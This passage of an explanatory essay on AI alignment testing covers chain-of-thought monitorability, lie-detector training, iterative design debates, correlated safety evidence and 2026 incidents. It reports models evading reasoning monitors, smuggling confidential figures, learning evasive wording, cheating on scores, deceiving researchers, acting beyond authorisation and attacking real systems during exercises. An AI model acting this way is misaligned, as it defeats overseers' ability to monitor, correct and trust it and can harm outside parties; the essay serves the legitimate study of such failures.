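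Whether a model mentions the hint is not conclusive evidence of whether its reasoning is faithful. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint, and that a model may mention it only in a final check, after reaching the answer by other means. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) proposes instead that reasoning is faithful if the prompt affects the answer through the reasoning. One test is to alter the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the reasoning was probably a justification for an answer the model would have given anyway.

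*Thought Branches* (2025) restarts models from different points in their reasoning to find where a hint takes effect. It considers the possibility that the written reasoning never mentions the hint, but the hint biases many small steps towards the suggested answer. Such experiments need no human label for the model's motive, because the researchers make the change and observe the result. They can show that the words in the reasoning affected the answer, but not that those words have the same meaning for the model as for a reader.

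### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reported that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In the tests, a second model read the reasoning and answered questions about what Astra had done, such as whether it had exploited a flaw in a coding task. Most of the decline came from Astra's reasoning being shorter and sometimes empty. In two sets of tests, Astra remained harder to monitor even when its reasoning was as long as Sol's. In those tests, OpenAI made a change to the task that shifted Astra's answers, while the reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification.

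Astra also has more control over what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI asked models to solve problems while obeying rules about their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. When the reasoning was between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. In one case, OpenAI told Astra not to think about a history question. Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug by the window, then answered the question correctly.

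OpenAI has found no sign that Astra can hide the reasoning a task requires inside unrelated text. If it cannot, the main danger is misbehaviour that needs no written reasoning, and Astra can do far more without written reasoning than earlier models could. Most of the evidence that it can evade monitoring comes from tests in which it was instructed to try. In one of these, which involved sabotaging OpenAI's own code, a specialised monitor with access to both the reasoning and the actions caught nearly every attempt.

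Monitoring scores also need ground truth. OpenAI compared the monitor's verdicts with labels from an automated grader, and on one set of tests most of the apparent misses turned out to be disagreements between the two. A score can also be higher because the model hides its behaviour less well. When the monitor could see only actions, it caught Astra more often than Sol on a task that involved smuggling out confidential figures. Both models had taken the figures, but Astra usually hid them in conspicuous blocks of code, while Sol used subtler methods such as the first letters of lines.

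According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts were alarmed by Astra's looped design, in which text passes through the same layers repeatedly. They were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique so far that models would reason without leaving anything readable. OpenAI is quite confident that the design did not cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning.

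### Training against a detector

A developer with a good lie detector might use it in training to penalise every report that sets it off. Training can then reduce the penalty by making the agent honest, or by changing whatever the detector measures while the agent still lies.

In the earlier example, when the agent reports a faulty repair as a success, the better probe gives a score of −2, which exposes the lie. Suppose training changes the relevant activation from −1 to +1 in such cases, while the agent still tracks the fault in another activation that the probe ignores. The probe now scores the lie at +2, the same as an honest report of success. A positive score was good evidence before training that the repair worked, but afterwards it could mean either that the agent had become honest or that the probe had stopped working, and the developer can't tell which from the score.

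Both results occur in practice. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) gives examples of false answers that, after training, scored much lower on a lie detector because they used evasive wording or partial truths. It concludes that such training is safest when the detector is highly accurate and a strong penalty keeps the model close to an honest one. The penalty helps for the same reason as in RLHF.

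AuditBench shows that a sign of a flaw can become much rarer while the flaw remains. Its models often confessed when asked, until the researchers trained them not to. They then confessed much less often but still behaved badly. Their training had also included examples of the bad behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show that the flaws would have persisted if the researchers had only penalised confessions.

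A measure can also become less reliable when nobody deliberately trains against it. OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not directly reward or penalise the content of Astra's reasoning to any significant extent, but Astra's control over that reasoning grew during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI is still investigating why.

With a planted flaw, researchers can train a model organism against a detector and test whether the detector stays reliable. Because they know what the flaw is, they can check whether the model has stopped lying or the detector has only stopped flagging its lies. *Did you lie?* did not train models against its detectors, and suggests that stronger claims about their reliability may require doing so.

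## Trial and error across successive systems

Researchers who train a model against a detector can tell whether the detector still works because they know which flaw they planted. Makers of ordinary products manage without such knowledge by building something, watching what goes wrong and fixing it, so a mistake in their tests may lead to nothing worse than a recall. If AI developers can work this way too, their data don't have to be correct from the start, as long as someone finds the errors in time to fix them.

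### How the loop can fail

John Wentworth (2022), in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, calls this process the iterative design loop and accepts that it works well in most technical fields. If it also works for AI alignment, he thinks people will probably survive the arrival of advanced AI. He therefore advises researchers to concentrate on ways it could fail. Two of these were already well known. Abilities might jump so suddenly that there is no second attempt, or a system might behave well to deceive its developers. Most of his examples require neither a sudden jump nor deception.

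In one example, a software executive pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers fix some faults and hide others by making the program fail silently. Suppose the program starts with 100 visible faults, and in each round the developers fix 60% of the faults they can see and hide another 30%. After one round, the dashboard shows 10 faults, but 40 still affect customers. After two rounds, it shows 1, but 34 still affect customers. Further rounds achieve almost nothing, because 33 of those 34 faults no longer appear on the dashboard.

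Wentworth thinks RLHF works like the executive's bonus. Training fixes some problems, but it also favours behaviour whose faults people overlook, even when the system is neither highly capable nor deliberately deceptive. He calls RLHF "uniquely terrible" among alignment methods because it makes the remaining problems harder to see.

Problems can also appear too slowly for short tests to catch. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, and no laboratory test of an engine would have revealed what lead does to people. A test would have had to run for decades on a large population, and the public's use of leaded petrol was in effect that test.

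A problem may also go unnoticed because nobody looks for it. Wentworth imagines a user asking an AI system for a cheap fusion generator that anyone could build in a garage. The design works, but the user never asks whether it could easily be turned into a bomb, a question the system would have answered correctly. Asking the system what to look for helps only if the user can judge the reply. Suppose one adviser warns a medieval lord who has never heard of gunpowder that his enemy's strange powder will explode, while another says it is for a harmless ritual. The lord can't easily tell which adviser to believe.

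Wentworth considers the objection that organisations reward people for hiding problems all the time, and humanity is still here. He replies that wiping out humanity was hard with twentieth-century technology. This is a fair reply about the stakes, but it also implies that people have usually survived the disasters that exposed hidden problems and could learn from them, as governments did when they eventually banned leaded petrol for cars. His argument therefore holds only if some AI failures are both hidden and too large to recover from.

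### Yudkowsky on beliefs and goals

In point 21 of his list for MIRI, Yudkowsky argues that training corrects a system's beliefs much more reliably than its goals. False beliefs lead to wrong predictions, and training adjusts whatever produced them. These corrections all push in the same direction because there is roughly one right answer to what the world is like. But many different goals are possible, and a system can pursue a wrong one without making wrong predictions. If that goal leads to good behaviour in every training case, training won't correct it. Yudkowsky concludes that a system's abilities will extend to new situations further than its alignment will. His evidence is human evolution, which selected people for having descendants. It produced a species that can reach the Moon but no longer closely pursues the aim of having descendants.

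In the payroll example, an agent that believes no shift runs past midnight will soon fail a test, but an agent whose only goal is to pass the tests may never fail any.

The contrast between false beliefs and wrong goals is less sharp than it first appears. False beliefs also survive when nothing tests them, so an agent could go on believing that every depot uses the same format. And people do resist wrong goals once they notice the results. If the small depot's staff complain about their pay, the company can add their payslips to the training data. The important difference is that a wrong prediction can be corrected automatically by comparing it with what happens next, whereas correcting a wrong goal requires someone to see the result and judge it to be bad. Evolution is also an imperfect comparison, because developers can examine a system and design new cases to separate the goals they think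 of, which natural selection could not do with early humans.

### How much partial success is worth

A reader objected that Wentworth presents a false choice between a loop that works and one that fails, because methods such as RLHF repair some problems and hide others. The reader prefers a continuous scale with a threshold somewhere on it, above which people survive. In the dashboard example, the developers removed 66 faults out of 100. That was enough if the product is safe with 40 faults, but not if it is safe only with fewer than 10. In that case, more rounds of the same kind won't help.

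Wentworth answered that problems people can readily see will get fixed whether or not any alignment researcher works on RLHF, because customers complain, engineers record faults and companies pay testers. Extra research on RLHF would matter only if the threshold lay just beyond what ordinary business achieves, which he thought very unlikely. The reader thought such research was more likely to matter. If done in advance, it might make RLHF good enough, for example by combining it with debate, or might expose its failures early enough for someone to develop a better method.

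Wentworth then said his real view was simpler, and put the probability that the loop fails for advanced AI close to 1. As the reader pointed out, this is different from claiming that intermediate cases are rare. The dashboard and leaded petrol examples show that the loop can fail, but they are not evidence for any particular probability of failure, let alone one close to 1.

### The first critical attempt

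Yudkowsky's case for near-certainty rests on what he calls the first critical try. Once a system is powerful enough to kill everyone if it is misaligned, developers can't learn from that mistake. Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, accepts this but rejects the claim that developers can learn nothing about alignment from earlier failures. He thinks Yudkowsky often conflates the two. He expects researchers to learn a great deal from small models of alignment failures and from trying to understand how systems work internally. In his view, alignment is unusual because nothing forces developers to solve these problems before they build a more powerful system, and they get no clear indication of which experiments resemble the real danger. He thinks this makes alignment a far harder problem for institutions, but not a harder scientific problem.

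Yudkowsky accepts that weaker systems can provide "all sorts of information", but he doubts that it will cover the problems that matter, because some may appear only at dangerous levels of ability or return after an early fix. Developers could try to produce these problems ahead of time, as they do with planted flaws. For that to be enough, they would have to foresee all the dangerous ones, produce each in the right form, and find solutions that still work in a more powerful system. Yudkowsky also guesses that about half of a superintelligence's alignment problems will appear only after it can fake good behaviour. This figure follows from his assumption that such faking arises about midway through the sequence of problems, for which he gives no separate evidence.

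So the two men disagree mainly about how much carries over from safe failures to dangerous ones. Another reader of Wentworth's essay distinguishes fixing problems found in products from fixing problems in purpose-built tests. A developer that can't see the faults in its products could still make progress on faults planted in tests, where the truth is known. That reader also doubts that there will be a single critical attempt. If abilities and dangers grow gradually, imperfect tools will have more chances to help.

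### Research that has to use proxies

Bowkis and colleagues explain why purpose-built tests may not be enough either. They consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps to research the alignment of the next. At every stage, the researchers combine their evidence into a safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next system is pursuing a hidden objective. They can't check that estimate by giving the system a chance to do serious harm, so they have to use proxies, such as honesty tests, planted flaws and probes, and then decide what the results imply about the real system.

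Bowkis and colleagues call such a decision a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task, meaning a fuzzy task that people systematically misjudge. People do some other fuzzy tasks reliably. For example, they can recognise a bus in a picture, though nobody can write down exactly what makes a picture show a bus. They are less reliable at judging whether an experiment on a small model is evidence about a much larger one.

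Scientists make many such judgements and often get them wrong. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, until Michelson and Morley's experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity led them to abandon the idea. Physics recovered because others could build on the idea, test it and find that it was wrong. Bowkis and colleagues observe that this process works well in physics and less well in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to verify. In alignment, a mistaken assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone notices the error.

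They expect errors by AI agents doing research to be harder to catch than human researchers' errors, even if the agents aren't trying to sabotage anything. The agents may produce more work than people have time to check. Training the agents on human approval also leaves in their work the errors that reviewers tend to miss. And the errors may be unfamiliar. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the purpose of a test to the model taking it. Few human researchers would make this mistake or think to look for it.

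This is a strong argument against treating an assessment as verified just because people have reviewed it. It doesn't show how often such assessments are wrong. Bowkis and colleagues give examples of errors in AI-generated research, including false proofs that look convincing, but they give no error rate for judgements about alignment. By their own argument, that rate would be very hard to measure.

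### Ten papers with one assumption

Even if each study is sound, researchers can combine the results wrongly. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that each provide evidence that a new system is not scheming. If all ten depend on the same theory of how AI agents behave, the combined evidence is much weaker than it looks.

To illustrate how much weaker, suppose that before reading any papers, developers think there is a 50% chance that the system is scheming. A safe system always gets a reassuring result. If a paper's central assumption is true, a scheming system gets a reassuring result half the time. If the assumption is false, the paper's method can't detect scheming, so the result is always reassuring. Each assumption has an 80% chance of being true.

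A scheming system therefore has a 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6 probability of getting a reassuring result from a single paper. If ten papers depend on ten unrelated assumptions, the probability that all ten are reassuring is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.006. If they share one assumption, it is 0.8 × 0.5¹⁰ + 0.2, or about 0.201. A safe system gets ten reassuring results in either case, so the remaining chance that the system is scheming is 0.006/1.006, or about 0.6%, with unrelated assumptions and 0.201/1.201, or about 17%, with a shared one.

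| Reassuring papers | Chance of scheming, separate assumptions | Chance of scheming, one shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| 5 | 7.2% | 18.4% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 16.7% |
| 100 | Practically zero | 16.7% |

Someone who treated the ten papers as independent evidence would underestimate the chance of scheming by a factor of nearly 28. Ninety more papers of the same kind would hardly change the correct estimate, but one further study that raised confidence in the shared assumption from 80% to 95% would lower it to 4.8%.

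The calculation is easy because the shared assumption is known. Papers may also share a source of error that nobody has noticed, such as a bias in the AI agents that wrote them, in the people who reviewed them or in the methods that both regard as standard. Comparing papers two at a time may not reveal it. Suppose results A, B and C are each wrong half the time, and C is wrong exactly when A and B are both right or both wrong. Any two of them look independent, but all three are wrong together 25% of the time, rather than the 12.5% expected if all three were independent.

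The same arithmetic applies to safeguards. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) imagine ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten safeguards fail together once in 10 billion cases. If they always fail together, the chance that all ten fail is 10%. Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques with seven conditions that might defeat them, and tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of these weaknesses. Their comparison is theoretical and doesn't measure any correlations. Still, it gives developers a reason to prefer an unreliable safeguard that fails for unusual reasons to a better one that fails alongside the rest.

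Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from other safety-critical fields, where engineers map how pieces of evidence depend on each other. Developers could also base their assessment on fewer papers, which would make those dependencies easier to trace. But if an AI agent chooses the papers, the assessment depends on its judgement of which ones matter.

### Failures that researchers could measure

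Trial and error can be very effective when a failure can be scored. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AI agents to reduce ten known problems in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to disguised harmful requests. For each problem, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried each for about half an hour on a single chip and received a score from three to five benchmarks.

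The researchers scored a method on each benchmark by what share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. A rise from 40% to 70%, for example, closes half the gap. They combined the scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together before taking a root. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would therefore score zero overall, so an agent couldn't succeed by improving only the easy ones. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

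For all ten problems, the highest-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and reduced the bad behaviour in almost every comparison using Petri, an auditing tool that tests a model in simulated conversations. When agents worked against only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over. A method is evidently much less likely to do well by accident on several different measurements of the same problem than on one.

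The agents also beat 28 experienced safety researchers, who proposed methods for seven of the problems. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the researchers closed 20%. This difference reflects feedback as much as talent, because the researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

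Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a better score by chance. None of the 39 became a reported result, although the researchers warn that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

The study first appeared as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title's restriction to "well-characterized" failures matters because agents have no score to improve if a failure has no benchmark. Slow failures also allow fewer trials. An agent that needs half an hour for each training run can fit up to 96 runs into 48 hours, but if a failure shows up only after three days of work, a year allows about 120 runs one after another. Chen and colleagues therefore expect alignment to improve more slowly than abilities, for which feedback is easier to get. They also didn't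 test whether their repairs survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, so they can't rule out Yudkowsky's prediction that a problem will return after its first repair.

### A shelved model and its successor

OpenAI cancelled the planned October 2026 release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model had disregarded instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI described the problem more mildly, saying the model wasn't good enough at staying within its authorisation or telling users what it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI also paused training of its most capable models after a series of security incidents, and resumed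 only after cutting off the models' internet access.

These decisions count against the view that commercial pressure always wins. A test revealed a fault, people recognised it as serious, and the company gave up a planned product. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) adds that the company now requires safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, and stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training.

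One success is weak evidence about how much OpenAI's tests miss. Tests that catch 90% of models with serious faults would be only 1.8 times as likely to catch this one as tests that catch 50%. To estimate the catch rate properly, someone would have to know how many faulty models passed.

GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, nearly two months after OpenAI dropped its predecessor. According to the system card, as quoted by thezvi, it did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. It also showed more signs of recognising tests and, in some of them, was better at evading monitors of its reasoning. thezvi expects tests to become more misleading as models improve, and infers from the similar scores that OpenAI is losing ground. That may be right, but the scores can't settle it, because they would look the same if the new model behaved as well as GPT-6 Astra in real use and had only become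 better at recognising tests.

### Incidents that the tests did not predict

In four cybersecurity exercises, Anthropic's models broke into real outside systems. The instructions said there was no internet access, but the exercises were connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic acknowledges in its September 2026 assessment that its pre-release checks had given it no warning of misalignment this severe. It had never tested its models on an exercise that mixed signs of reality with signs of simulation and had no solution within the permitted limits.

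Once the company knew about the problem, it could build that test. Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most worrying incident, took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%. This is an example of the design loop, but the improvement is hard to interpret because the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true in the test.

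Finding the incidents also took several attempts. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three. Staff found the fourth, from January, while gathering transcripts for METR's independent investigation. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. But this search first filtered for signs of internet access, then relied on Claude to read the 9.2 million transcripts flagged by the filter. It could not find a serious failure that involved no internet access, and Claude may have missed some failures among the flagged transcripts. One of Anthropic's newer monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

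Anthropic had to correct its explanation too. In July, it reported that the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It now thinks the models interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and regrets relying so heavily on what they said they believed. It expects its tests still have other gaps.

Chen and colleagues propose a way to study such gaps. Researchers would train a model to predict each new generation's failures from what developers knew about the previous one, then compare its predictions with the failures later found. The incidents of 2026 would be a hard test, since Anthropic's own evaluations didn't predict them. A good record would be evidence that developers can foresee some problems before they cause harm. But the predictions could be checked only against failures that somebody eventually noticed. If every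 generation of payroll agent had underpaid the small depot and nobody had complained, the model's score wouldn't suffer for missing the error.
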